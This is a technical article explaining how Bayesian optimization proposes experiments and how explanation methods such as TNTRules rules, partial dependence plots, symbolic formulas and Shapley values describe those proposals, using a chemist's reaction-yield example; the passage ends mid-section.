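# Explaining Bayesian optimization recommendations to scientists and engineers

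## How Bayesian optimization chooses the next experiment

Bayesian optimization finds good settings for a process when each trial is slow or expensive. Software fits a statistical model to the trials so far, scores untried settings, and proposes the one with the highest score. Chemists use it to tune reactions, materials scientists to search for catalysts, and machine-learning engineers to set training parameters. The method works best with no more than about 20 adjustable quantities and at most a few hundred trials, according to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018).

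A chemist who wants a higher yield from a catalytic reaction enters her results so far, and the software returns only a temperature of 85 °C and a catalyst loading of 2.5 mol%. Testing this proposal will take a day and some expensive catalyst, and it may go against her own judgment. She cannot tell whether the software chose these values because it predicts a good yield or because the model has no data in that part of the range. *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) points out the irony that people use an opaque method to optimize processes that are themselves opaque. *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2024) attributes a lack of trust in the method to this opacity. It cites surveys in which most AI researchers preferred to tune their models by hand, although an earlier study had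 found that manual search did worse than random search. Opacity may well be part of the reason, but habit would also explain the survey answers.

What reasons can anyone give the chemist for such a proposal, and do they help her? Can she use them to check that the procedure behind the proposal is gathering information?

### The loop

A run begins with a few experiments that no model has chosen. The chemist can pick them at random, spread them evenly over the allowed ranges, or start from settings she already trusts. After that, four steps repeat:

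1. Fit the surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the yield at untried settings.
2. Score the candidates with an acquisition function, a formula that turns the surrogate's prediction at a setting into a single number.
3. Run the experiment with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and return to the first step.

The run usually ends when the budget runs out. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for working scientists, also lists subtler rules, such as stopping when recent improvements become small or when the highest score falls below a threshold. The final answer is the best setting the chemist has measured or, when the measurements are noisy, the setting with the best predicted yield.

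Bayesian optimization is appealing because it can reduce the number of experiments needed. By the same tutorial's estimate, a typical materials problem has 5 to 15 design variables, and one round of experiments can take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. In one of its examples, chemists searched for a catalyst for splitting water in acid. They could vary the volume of ruthenium precursor, the volume of water, and the temperature and duration of the heat treatment, and even a coarse grid over these four variables gave tens of thousands of candidates. They could measure activity fairly quickly, but a stability test could run for hundreds of hours. So they ran the loop on activity first, kept the region where the model predicted good activity, and ran a second loop on stability inside it, one candidate at a time. They found a copper-doped ruthenium oxide that was both active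 and durable.

Finding the setting with the highest acquisition score is itself a search problem. With a small grid, the software can score every candidate, but over continuous ranges it has to climb towards a maximum from several starting points. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) warn that the score generally has more than one peak, though they add that standard search heuristics work well in practice. The acquisition function and this search together make up the selector. If the search stops at a lower peak, an explanation that starts from "this setting scored highest" is false.

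Laboratories with parallel reactors want a batch of proposals at once. A common approach is to pick one setting, assume a result for it, refit the surrogate and pick the next. Later proposals in the batch therefore depend on results that nobody has measured.

### Mean and standard deviation

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a normal distribution over the true yield f(x) at every setting x. The mean is the best single guess, and the standard deviation (sd) measures how far off that guess might be. As Frazier explains, f(x) lies within 1.96 sd of the mean with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold.

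Both numbers come from a kernel, a function c(x, x′) that states how strongly the yields at two settings vary together. Nearby settings get a high value and distant ones a value near zero. Let m be the yield that the chemist would expect anywhere before seeing data, y the list of yields she has measured, s the sd of the measurement noise, C the table of kernel values between all pairs of past experiments, and **c** the list of kernel values between x and each past experiment. Then

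mean(x) = m + **c**ᵀ (C + s²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

sd²(x) = c(x, x) − **c**ᵀ (C + s²I)⁻¹ **c**

where I is the identity matrix. In words, the mean starts at the prior guess and moves towards the measured yields, and it moves further for settings that resemble the measured ones. The sd starts at its prior value and shrinks for the same settings.

With a single past experiment, the matrices reduce to ordinary numbers. Suppose the chemist's prior guess is a 50% yield with a standard deviation (sd) of 10 points, her measurement noise has an sd of 2 points, and her first experiment yields 70%. For the setting she has just run, the formulas give a mean of 69.2% and an sd of 2.0 points. The mean is slightly below 70% because the formulas combine the noisy measurement with the prior. For a setting whose yield has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, the mean is 65.4% and the sd is 6.2 points. For a distant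 setting with a correlation near zero, the mean and sd stay close to their prior values of 50% and 10 points.

The sd in these formulas is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about f(x) that more data would remove. The noise s is aleatoric uncertainty, the amount by which each new reading scatters however often she repeats the experiment. If a screen labels a value only "uncertainty", she has to guess which of the two it is.

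All of this depends on the kernel. Its parameters, especially the distance over which yields stay correlated, usually come from the same few experiments. If the fitted distance is too long, the surrogate's standard deviation will be too small in untested regions, and every score calculated from it will be wrong too.

### Three scoring rules

In *Unbounded Bayesian Optimization via Regularization* (2015), the common acquisition functions fall into three families: optimistic, improvement-based and information-based.

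The optimistic rule is the **upper confidence bound**:

score(x) = mean(x) + k × sd(x)

Srinivas and colleagues justify scoring each setting by its mean plus k times its sd by describing what happens when a rule uses only one of the two. A rule that always takes the highest mean is "too greedy too soon" and tends to settle on a minor peak. A rule that always takes the highest sd wastes experiments, because it reduces uncertainty everywhere, including places where a good yield is unlikely. Choosing a setting for its predicted yield is called exploitation, choosing it for its uncertainty is called exploration, and a larger k gives more weight to exploration. The score is also a yield that the true value, f(x), will probably not exceed. At k = 2, f(x) has a 2.3% chance of being above the score under the model.

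Programs use different names for k, the multiplier on the sd, which can be misleading. Srinivas and colleagues multiply the sd by the square root of a parameter β, while Yu and colleagues, in their definition and sample code, multiply it by β itself. So β = 4 means k = 2 in the first convention and k = 4 in the second.

**Expected improvement** has no such dial. It is the average amount by which f(x) would beat the best yield so far, with every shortfall counted as zero:

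EI(x) = (mean − best) × Φ(z) + sd × φ(z), with z = (mean − best)/sd

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. Expected improvement rises with both the mean and the standard deviation, since a wider distribution puts more of its probability above the current best.

**Information gain** ignores whether the yield is good. Srinivas and colleagues define it as the entropy of the measurements (a standard measure of how unpredictable they are) minus the entropy that would remain if one already knew f. For one noisy measurement at x this comes to

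gain(x) = ½ ln(1 + sd²/noise²)

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For a Gaussian there is a convenient way to read it: a gain of g nats divides the sd at that setting by e to the power g. And because the reading depends on the function only through its value at x, the same number is the gain about the whole function. Choosing experiments by information gain alone is Bayesian experimental design, and Yu and colleagues place it as the special case of optimization in which every outcome is equally welcome.

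### One formula, three different experiments

Some way into her run the chemist has three candidates left. The noise sd is 2 and her best measured yield is 70.

| Candidate | Mean | sd | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Score, k = 5 | Expected improvement | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | **72** | 74 | 80 | **0.80** | 0.35 |
| B | 64 | 6 | 70 | **76** | 94 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
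| C | 50 | 10 | 60 | 70 | **100** | 0.08 | **1.63** |

With k = 1 she should run A, the safe refinement of what already works. With k = 2 she should run B, and with k = 5 she should run C, which has the worst predicted yield of the three. The data, surrogate and formula are the same in each case. The recommendation switches from A to B at k = 1.5 and from B to C at k = 3.5. As k grows further, the mean stops mattering and the formula ranks settings by sd alone.

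The sample code in the tutorial by Yu and colleagues uses k = 2, and their example for the software package HEBO uses k = 3. Both values lead to B. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the average shortfall from the best possible yield shrinks towards zero if k follows a particular schedule and the function comes from the assumed Gaussian process. With 1,000 candidates, in the tenth round and at 90% confidence, that schedule gives a larger value, k ≈ 5.4, and the chemist would run C. Practitioners often tune k by rule of thumb instead. Either way, someone has to choose k, and that choice can affect the next experiment as much as anything in the data.

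Expected improvement favors A here, but a difference of two points of yield (one noise sd) in a single past measurement would change the proposal to B. If her best yield so far had been 72 instead of 70, the values would be 0.17 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.05 for C. C has by far the lowest value in both cases, which fits the criticism in *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (Garrido-Merchán, 2025) that expected improvement scores each setting using only that setting's prediction and tends to exploit more than it explores.

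Information gain is highest for C, because measuring C once would shrink its sd from 10 to about 2, a factor of 5.1, while measuring A would shrink its sd only from 2 to 1.4. Repeat measurements add much less information. *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) shows that gains from successive measurements add up, with each gain calculated from the sd left at that point. A second run at C would add only 0.34 nats, slightly less than a first run at A.

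When the noise is the same at every setting, ranking experiments by information gain gives the same order as ranking them by sd. Real noise often varies with the setting, so the most uncertain experiment may not be the most informative. For example, if hot runs are hard to reproduce and C's noise sd is 10 instead of 2, its information gain falls to 0.35 nats and B becomes the most informative experiment.

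The model gives C only a 2.3% chance of beating 70, so running it would teach the chemist a lot about a part of the range that almost certainly doesn't contain the best yield. For this reason, Garrido-Merchán favors rules that maximize information about the optimum, such as its location, over rules that maximize information about the whole function. He reports that rules of the first kind typically outperform the alternatives. His survey covers exactly those rules, so it is not a neutral comparison, but the distinction is sound because "information gain" is unclear unless we specify what the information is about.

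Seeking information about the whole function has two further side effects. First, the chemist's results don't affect which experiments are proposed, as long as the kernel's parameters stay fixed. The formula for sd uses the places where she measured but not the yields, so a selector that maximizes this gain would produce the same list of experiments if it computed them all before the first reaction (Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad, 2026, *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*). Second, proposals crowd into the corners of the allowed ranges, such as hottest and most dilute or coldest and most concentrated, because the sd is systematically larger near the edges, which have neighbors on one side only. Jarl and colleagues found that at small budgets this could make the sequential choice worse than a plan fixed in advance. A chemist who receives one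 extreme proposal after another may therefore be seeing the selector follow its formula, not a bug.

The upper confidence bound changes as results come in. Suppose she runs B at k = 2 and measures 68. The mean at B moves nine-tenths of the way from 64 to 68, to 67.6, and its sd drops from 6 to 1.9, so B's score falls from 76 to 71.4. If the two settings are uncorrelated, A's score stays at 74 and A is the next proposal. The more correlated they are, the more the result also shifts the prediction for A.

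### What there is to explain

Asked "why this experiment?", a scientist could mean three separate things, and the methods for explaining Bayesian optimization divide along the same lines.

She may want to know what the surrogate has learned, for example that yield rises with temperature up to some point and that loading hardly matters above 2 mol%. She could publish this knowledge about the process, or at least about the model of it, but it does not explain why the software proposed a particular experiment. If the software proposes C, an explanation of C's prediction would show her why the expected yield is only 50%, but a low expected yield gives her little reason to run C.

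In that case, she needs to know why this point scored highest. For the upper confidence bound, simple arithmetic gives part of the answer. At k = 2, B's mean is 6 points lower than A's but its uncertainty term is 8 points higher, so its total score is 2 points higher. Rodemann and colleagues go further and divide the score among the reaction's parameters using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. They apply the method to the acquisition function, whereas machine learning researchers usually apply it to the prediction.

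Then there is the behavior of the selector over a whole run. A single proposal says little about the rule behind it. The choice of B is consistent with an upper confidence bound at any k between 1.5 and 3.5, and with expected improvement if the best yield so far was 72. Forty proposals in a row narrow things down a good deal more. Rodemann and colleagues plotted, for each iteration of runs on a test function, how much each parameter contributed to the score through the mean and how much through the uncertainty. They did this once with k = 1 and once with k = 10, and averaged over 30 proposals at each iteration. (They minimize their outcome, so they subtract the uncertainty term instead of adding it.)

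An online explanation comes with each proposal during the run, so the chemist can refuse an experiment before using any catalyst on it. In the system that Adachi and colleagues built for battery design, the expert sees two candidates in each round, with the surrogate's mean and standard deviation and the Shapley values for both, and picks one. After the experiment, she also gets an estimate of the probability that she picked correctly. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) has a similar display, with each input's contribution to the score, the predicted mean and the uncertainty, so that experts can discard a candidate when the contributions clash with what they know. A post-hoc explanation comes after the run, too late to prevent a bad experiment, but it draws on all the data, so it is a better basis for conclusions about the process.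 Online explanations have less data behind them, and in the first rounds they describe a surrogate fitted to perhaps ten experiments.

Every formula above belongs to a fixed selector, one whose rule a person wrote down. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) notes that, under a Gaussian process, the popular formulas use the model only through its predicted mean and variance. A chemist who has those two numbers for a candidate, and either k or the best yield so far, depending on the formula, can check the score with a calculator. A learned selector replaces the formula with a network trained on earlier optimization tasks. The software can still show her a mean and standard deviation for each candidate, but there is no k to look up and no written rule that leads from those numbers to the proposal.

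## Rules that summarize where good settings lie

Suppose the chemist's run ends with 85 °C and 2.5 mol% as the best setting. Her heater drifts and the catalyst is expensive, so she wants to know how far she can move from that setting before the yield drops, and whether a very different combination would do almost as well. A short list of rules could answer both questions. One rule might read: IF the temperature is between 80 and 90 °C and the loading is between 2.2 and 3.0 mol%, THEN the yield is between 64% and 76%.

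Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025), in *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*, present an algorithm that extracts such rules from the surrogate after a run. They call it TNTRules, short for Tune-No-Tune Rules. They wrote it for people who calibrate engines, align lasers or tune other hardware, and who receive the result of an optimization without having taken part in it. Such users, they argue, need a range around the best setting and also ranges around good alternatives, if the outcome has more than one peak. An earlier rule miner by the same three researchers, RXBO, also groups settings into rules. By their account it ignores the model's uncertainty when it forms the groups, and it does not identify several optima. (They minimize the outcome, so what they call a minimum is a peak here.)

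### From 40 points to a rule

Their worked example has one adjustable quantity, x, and a curve that they know in advance:

f(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²) + exp(−(x − 6)²/10) + 1/(x² + 1)

The highest peak is at x = 2, where f is about 1.40. There are lower peaks of about 1.05 near x = 0 and 1.03 near x = 6. A Gaussian process fitted to this curve serves as the surrogate.

TNTRules first draws 40 values of x uniformly from the allowed range (1,000 in the main tests). It does not use the experiments from the run because they are few and clustered around the good settings. Drawing new points takes almost no compute, since each needs only a prediction from the surrogate. Each point becomes a row containing x, the predicted mean and the sd.

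The software then groups the rows by hierarchical clustering. At the start every row is a cluster of its own, and at each step the software merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread inside clusters. This is Ward's criterion, and the cost of merging clusters A and B is

cost(A, B) = |A| × |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖Ā − B̄‖²

where |A| is the number of rows in A and Ā is their average. Two single rows at distance d cost d²/2 to merge, while two clusters of ten rows at the same distance cost 5d², so large clusters join late unless they lie close together. After 39 mergers the 40 rows form a single tree. Because the sd is one of the entries, two neighboring settings can land in different branches if the model is much surer of one than of the other.

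The software has to cut the tree to get usable groups, and the usual method cuts it at a chosen distance. TNTRules instead rescales the variances of the leaves' predicted means to between 0 and 1, and merges leaves only if their variance is no larger than a threshold in that range. In the example, the cluster around the highest peak covered a wide range of x when the tree was cut by distance, and cutting by variance gave tighter groups.

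Each cluster then becomes a box, written as an IF-THEN rule. The IF part gives the smallest and largest x in the cluster, and the THEN part gives the lowest value of mean − 2 sd and the highest value of mean + 2 sd. For instance, if the cluster around the peak ran from 1.5 to 2.5 and the sd were 0.02 throughout, the rule would be "IF x is between 1.5 and 2.5, THEN f is between 1.17 and 1.44." With several parameters, the box has one range for each.

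Most boxes are of no interest to anyone, so the last step ranks them. The ranking score combines four measures:

interest = 0.2 × coverage + 0.2 × support + 0.1 × confidence + 0.5 × relevance

Coverage is the share of the search space inside the box. Support is the share of sampled points that satisfy both the IF part and the THEN part, and confidence is support divided by coverage. Relevance is the highest log-likelihood the Gaussian process gives to any sampled point in the box. Chakraborty and colleagues added it to pick out regions where the optimum probably lies.

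That last choice is odd because a likelihood measures how well a value fits the model's prediction, not how good the value is. If the software evaluates it at the predicted mean, as the published algorithm suggests, the likelihood depends only on the standard deviation and is highest where the prediction is least uncertain. An optimizer usually runs many experiments near good settings, so the least uncertain region is often the best one too. But after a run with a large k, which spreads the experiments out, a poor region that was measured thoroughly could rank just as high.

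Chakraborty and colleagues use a genetic search to find thresholds for cutting the tree that do well on support, relevance and the number of rules together, then take the solution with the most rules. More rules mean smaller boxes, and the ranking step shortens the list afterwards.

### Tune or leave alone

Long IF parts are hard to read, so TNTRules can also show a single rule as a bar chart. A sensitivity analysis of the surrogate, using only points inside the box, identifies the parameters whose adjustment could improve the result. The chart colors these differently from the parameters to leave alone, and the length of each bar shows the tuning range.

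In one example, the task is to set the training parameters of a small neural network. The advice is to leave the optimizer, activation function, number of neurons and patience (how long training continues without improvement) as they are, because the surrogate already rates them as optimal. The user should change the batch size from 64 and can adjust the number of passes over the data between 19 and 49. This advice is short enough to act on, but it does not name a better batch size, and "do not tune" is ambiguous. A parameter may be at a sharp optimum, where changing it would make the results much worse, or it may hardly affect them. The chemist would want to know which before letting the temperature drift.

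### How the rules scored

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method without human participants. They compared it with RXBO, with decision rules like those from a decision tree, and with RuleXAI, a package that explains machine-learning models through rules. Their main score is fidelity, which they also call correctness. They draw random points from inside the rules' boxes and calculate the share for which the Gaussian process's prediction falls inside the THEN interval.

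The first five problems in the table are standard test functions with two parameters. In the other six, the optimizer tuned the training of a neural network, with 6 parameters for a small network (MLP) or ResNet and 11 for Xception. The networks were trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) or California house prices. Each cell gives the number of rules and then the fidelity.

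| Problem | TNTRules | RXBO | Decision rules | RuleXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth | 1 / 0.98 | 5 / 0.97 | 1,000 / 0.92 | 12 / 0.42 |
| Matyas | 1 / 0.99 | 6 / 0.97 | 1,000 / 0.90 | 50 / 0.48 |
| Himmelblau | 4 / 0.99 | 25 / 0.94 | 1,000 / 0.98 | 35 / 0.55 |
| Hölder table | 4 / 0.98 | 12 / 0.98 | 1,000 / 0.77 | 55 / 0.41 |
| Cross-in-tray | 4 / 0.99 | 9 / 0.99 | 1,000 / 0.97 | 127 / 0.99 |
| MLP, MNIST | 23 / 0.85 | 62 / 0.80 | 141 / 0.02 | 42 / 0.01 |
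| MLP, housing | 22 / 0.82 | 34 / 0.61 | 154 / 0.01 | 34 / 0.01 |
| ResNet, MNIST | 3 / 1.00 | 55 / 0.97 | 1,000 / 0.93 | 117 / 0.86 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 12 / 1.00 | 57 / 0.99 | 1,000 / 0.98 | 106 / 0.72 |
| Xception, MNIST | 4 / 1.00 | 69 / 0.99 | 56 / 0.98 | 141 / 0.99 |
| Xception, CIFAR-10 | 5 / 0.81 | 21 / 0.80 | 977 / 0.84 | 130 / 0.14 |

TNTRules stands out for the number of rules it returns. On the five test functions it returned 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4 rules, exactly the number of optima in each. Given 1,000 true function values instead of surrogate predictions, it returned 3, 6, 6, 3 and 4, which is still few but no longer an exact match. Much of the reduction comes from the ranking step, which discarded 98.5% of the rules that the clustering first produced. The decision rules are a weak baseline here because there were 1,000 of them for 1,000 sampled points, which amounts to memorizing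 the sample.

TNTRules leads RXBO in fidelity by at most 0.05 on the test functions, and the gap is wide only on the housing task. Two of the paper's tables disagree about the small network. One gives 23 rules and a fidelity of 0.85 for the digits and 22 rules and 0.82 for house prices, while the other swaps the two results. TNTRules beats RXBO on both tasks whichever table is right.

The claim that TNTRules beat every baseline on every measure is too strong. For Xception on CIFAR-10, the decision rules reached a fidelity of 0.84 and TNTRules 0.81. The difference is smaller than the run-to-run spread of 0.05 for TNTRules, and a gain of 0.03 does not justify reading 977 rules, but TNTRules still scored lower. Its results were also weaker on Himmelblau's function. On the other four test functions, the rule around the optimum that the optimizer had found scored at least 0.6 for interest, which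 Chakraborty and colleagues count as high. On Himmelblau's it scored between 0.4 and 0.6, which they count as moderate. They also used this function, with its four known optima, to choose among 16 clustering setups, so it is not an independent test of the setup they chose.

The ranking weights also matter a lot. In a test on the housing task, raising the relevance weight from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowering the coverage and support weights to 0.1 lengthened the list from 23 rules to 56, and fidelity fell from 0.85 to 0.76.

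For the neural networks, Chakraborty and colleagues kept rules with an interest score above 0.7. Support cannot exceed coverage, so if confidence and relevance are at most 1, the score is at most 0.6 + 0.4 × coverage. A rule can then pass 0.7 only if its box covers more than a quarter of the search space. Twenty-two boxes of that size would have to overlap heavily, unless the software rescales coverage before adding it to the score. A chemist would not learn much about where to work from 22 overlapping rules that each cover more than a quarter of her options.

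### What a fidelity of 0.99 means

The fidelity score depends on whether each prediction falls inside the rule's own interval, so a rule can score well just because its interval is wide. For example, a box that contains all three of the chemist's candidates, A, B and C, has a THEN interval from 30 (C's mean of 50 minus 2 sd) to 76 (B's mean of 64 plus 2 sd). All three predictions fall inside it, so the rule scores 1.00, but it cannot help her choose among them.

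The way the score is calculated nearly guarantees a high value. A cluster's interval runs from the lowest mean − 2 sd to the highest mean + 2 sd among its points, so it contains the predicted mean of every one of them. The score can drop below 1 only when the box also contains other settings, either from a different cluster or from between the sampled points. The 0.82 for house prices is therefore more informative than the 0.99s, because it shows that nearly one prediction in five inside the boxes fell outside an interval that already had 2 sd of slack on either side.

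The score also rises when the model is less certain. After only ten experiments, the standard deviations are large, so the intervals are wide and almost any prediction falls inside them.

A single rule whose box spans the full range of every parameter would score as well as possible on all three of the paper's criteria. The list would be as short as possible, the rule would mention every parameter, which the paper calls completeness, and practically every prediction would fall inside its interval. However, the boxes TNTRules selected for the test functions were tight, since rerunning the optimizer inside them reduced the search space by 98%. The paper gives no such figure for the neural networks. Reporting the average interval width next to the fidelity would have shown how tight the rules were.

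### Whose variance does the pruning use?

Chakraborty and colleagues present the variance cut as the step that brings the model's uncertainty into the rules. They reason that very uncertain regions need more human attention, so the method should separate them from the certain ones. However, the formula uses the variance of the predicted means across the leaves of a branch, which measures how much predictions differ between settings. It omits the surrogate's standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty of each prediction.

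The variance of the predicted means can be high where the surrogate is certain and low where it is uncertain. On a slope that the chemist has measured carefully, three neighboring settings might have predicted yields of 45, 55 and 65, each with an sd of 2. The variance of these predictions is 67, so the method tends to keep the settings in separate boxes. In a corner where she has no data, the surrogate falls back on its prior and predicts 50 everywhere, with an sd of 10. The variance there is zero, so the method merges the whole corner into one box. The paper describes the reverse, with small boxes in uncertain regions and large boxes in certain ones.

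Their example curve does not settle the question, because it is more than twice as steep on the sides of its peak at x = 2 as anywhere on the broad hill around x = 6. A limit on the spread of predictions would therefore cut small boxes near the peak however certain the model was. They also tested the same curve with added random noise (sd 1) about as large as the curve itself. Pruning by variance separated the scattered points, but pruning by distance did not. However, scattered values are a sign of noisy measurements, which is aleatoric uncertainty, and an optimizer explores mostly to reduce epistemic uncertainty.

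The surrogate's sd enters the method in two other places, as one of the entries that the clustering compares and as a term that widens the THEN interval. A chemist can therefore judge where the model is unsure by the width of the THEN interval, but the size of the box is a poor guide.

### Curves and formulas from lopsided data

Any summary of what a run has learned has to deal with the same problem, which is that the optimizer has looked closely at some settings and barely at others. A partial dependence plot is the most familiar summary. To draw one for temperature, the software fixes a temperature t, draws n random combinations of the other parameters, and averages the predictions:

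curve(t) = (1/n) × Σ mean(t, other settingsᵢ)

It then repeats this for every temperature on a grid. The average gives the same weight to combinations the chemist has tested and combinations far from any tested ones, so poor predictions from the untested regions can outweigh good ones.

*Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a misleading plot. For neural networks tuned on one dataset, the plot suggested that the error rises with the maximum number of units in the network, when it actually falls. A user who trusted the plot would have picked a smaller network and got a higher error.

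They propose drawing a confidence band around the curve, based on the surrogate's sd. The exact variance of an average depends on the correlations between the predictions, and getting those right requires the right kernel. They therefore use the average of the individual variances, which was less sensitive to a wrong kernel in their tests. Under the model, this is never smaller than the exact variance, so the band tends to be too wide. For two uncorrelated predictions with an sd of 6 each, the exact sd of the average is 4.2, while their method gives 6.

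Their other remedy uses a decision tree to divide the settings of the other parameters into sub-regions, so that the curves within each have a similar pattern of uncertainty, and draws a separate plot for each sub-region. The plot is more trustworthy in the well-explored sub-region that contains the best setting. Moosbauer and colleagues tested this on 35 tuning tasks with 200 trials each. After six splits, the band at the best setting was on average 51% to 62% narrower, depending on the parameter, and the match with the true curve improved by 12% to 25%. The "true" curve was itself a model's estimate, from a random forest fitted to 2,000 earlier trials per task without lopsided sampling. In separate tests on a synthetic function, the match sometimes got slightly worse when the optimizer had sampled very greedily (k = 0.1), for example by about 4% with five parameters and a single split.

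Unlike TNTRules, these plots use a tree of sub-regions to show where the run explored and where it didn't. But they cover only one or two parameters at a time, so they can hide interactions.

A formula can be more compact than a plot. *Symbolic Explanations for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Segel, Graf and colleagues, 2023) uses symbolic regression, which searches combinations of operators, constants and variables for a formula that fits the data. A genetic algorithm evolves candidate formulas and scores each by its error plus a penalty for every operation it contains. To choose the penalty, a user lowers it step by step until the formula gets longer without getting much more accurate.

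They compared three kinds of training data over 40 tuning tasks: the optimizer's own trials, random settings that they ran, and random settings whose outcome the surrogate predicted. The average errors against the true outcomes were 0.041, 0.031 and 0.027, respectively. The optimizer's own trials gave the worst formulas, as one would expect from lopsided data. Surrogate predictions beat real measurements only because of one task, where the formula for the measured data was badly wrong. Without that task, the errors are 0.026 for real measurements and 0.028 for surrogate predictions. This is still a good result for surrogate predictions, which need no new experiments. The surrogate itself had an error of 0.020, so replacing it with a readable formula loses some accuracy. This test is tougher than the fidelity score for TNTRules, since it compares the explanation with real outcomes and requires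 a single predicted value rather than an interval.

Formulas have a weakness of their own. For one neural network, Segel and colleagues ran the search twice on the same kind of data with different random seeds and got two expressions for the error, where α is the regularization strength:

error = 0.078 × exp((α / batch size)^¼)

error = 0.104 × √|sin α| + 0.07

At α = 0.01 and a batch size of 64, the two formulas give 8.7% and 8.0%, and the paper reports that they are quite similar within the allowed ranges. But only the first contains the batch size, so a reader who asked whether batch size matters would get a different answer depending on the seed. A separate importance analysis found that α matters more, which favors the second formula. The method also accepts only numerical parameters, so a chemist could not use it to compare solvents.

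Newer tools for tuning machine-learning models build on this work. *DeepCAVE* (Segel, Graf and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for visualizing tuning runs, and its documentation, AutoML's *Symbolic Explanations*, describes a feature that provides formulas alongside the plots. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, 2025) uses Shapley values for the same purpose. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) used TNTRules to generate explanations for an egg-cooking task in a trial with people.

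### When the surrogate is wrong

All of these summaries inherit the surrogate's mistakes. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that if the Gaussian process fits poorly, their rules can describe the model accurately and still be of little use to the reader. They do not measure how often that happens, but a newer method gives some idea of the size of the problem.

Manai, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual User Guidance for Improving Transparent Hyperparameter Tuning*, let a user ask how the settings would have to change to reach a given performance. They log thousands of tuning trials, fit a surrogate to the log, and use one of two programs, DiCE or CFNOW, to search the surrogate for settings that meet the target. Then they train the real model with the proposed settings to check the result. They measure performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share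 of the model's alarms that are correct with the share of true cases it catches.

On income data, DiCE's settings scored 0.72 in both the surrogate and the real model, but on the other three datasets the surrogate and the real models disagreed. For phishing websites, DiCE's settings did better than predicted, scoring 0.94 in the real models against 0.64 in the surrogate. For breast-cancer data, the surrogate predicted 0.50 for CFNOW's settings, and the real models scored 0.00. The log for that dataset had 6,989 trials, but the best surrogates explained only about 40% of the variation in performance. Manai and colleagues attribute much of this to the sampler, which kept returning to settings that already looked good, so the log did not cover the full range of outcomes. Their surrogates were tree-based models, not Gaussian processes, and the log also included deliberately damaged training data,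 so the numbers do not carry over directly to a chemist with 40 experiments. Still, a rule that matched such a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.99 would misdescribe how the real models perform.

TNTRules would not account for the acquisition function even with a better surrogate, because its only inputs are the search space, the Gaussian process and a few thresholds. If the chemist changes k from 2 to 5 after her last experiment, the next proposal switches from B to C, but the rules stay the same. Two selectors that happened to choose the same experiments would produce the same surrogate and therefore the same rules, even if one was designed to gain information and the other to find high yields. C, with its predicted yield of 50%, would also probably fall in a box that the ranking step discards.

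## Shapley values for a proposed experiment

An explanation of why the software proposed candidate B has to start from B's score, which is 76 at k = 2. In the master's thesis *Explaining Sequential Model-Based Optimization*, Croppi (2021) suggested using Shapley values to divide the score among the parameters. Rodemann and colleagues extended the method, named it ShapleyBO and presented it in 2025 at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. Unlike the rules from TNTRules, the Shapley values change when the chemist changes k.

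### Dividing a score among the parameters

Lloyd Shapley worked out the method in 1953 for cooperative games, in which several players earn a joint payoff and need a fair way to divide it. Here the players are the reaction's parameters and the payoff is the score.

The software needs a payoff for every subset S of the parameters. It holds the parameters in S at their proposed values, draws the others at random from their allowed ranges, and averages the score over the draws. Call this average v(S). With nothing fixed, v is the average score over the whole search space, and with everything fixed it is the score of the proposal. The share of parameter j is then

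share(j) = Σ |S|! (p − 1 − |S|)! / p! × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

where p is the number of parameters, |S| is the number of parameters in S, and the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain j. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the parameters in S come before j. In other words, the software fixes the parameters one at a time, records how much the average score changes when it fixes j, and averages that change over every possible order.

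Suppose the chemist's reaction has only two parameters, temperature and catalyst loading, and the payoffs for B are as follows.

| Fixed at B's values | Mean | sd | Score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| Temperature | 60 | 4 | 68 |
| Catalyst | 52 | 8 | 68 |
| Both | 64 | 6 | 76 |

Fixing the temperature first raises the score from 60 to 68, and fixing it second raises the score from 68 to 76. The temperature's share is the average of these two gains, 8 points. The catalyst also gets 8 points.

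Shapley values are the only way of dividing a payoff that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the score of the proposal minus the average score, here 76 − 60 = 16.
- **Symmetry:** two parameters that always change the payoff by the same amount get the same share.
- **Dummy player:** a parameter that never changes the payoff gets nothing. If stirring speed does not affect the score, its share is zero.
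- **Linearity:** the shares of a weighted sum of two payoffs are the same weighted sum of the separate shares.

Averaging over all orders matters when parameters interact. Croppi compares Shapley values with ablation analysis, which switches parameters one by one from a reference setting to the proposed one, always making the most helpful switch next. In the test problem, the optimizer minimizes θ₁ + θ₂ × θ₃, and the proposal sets all three parameters to zero. θ₂ and θ₃ play identical roles, so they should get equal credit. But ablation analysis gave θ₂ 31% of the improvement and θ₃ only 3%, because changing θ₃ made little difference once θ₂ was near zero. The exact Shapley values give each of them a sixth of the improvement.

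### The mean part and the uncertainty part

Because the upper confidence bound is a weighted sum, linearity gives

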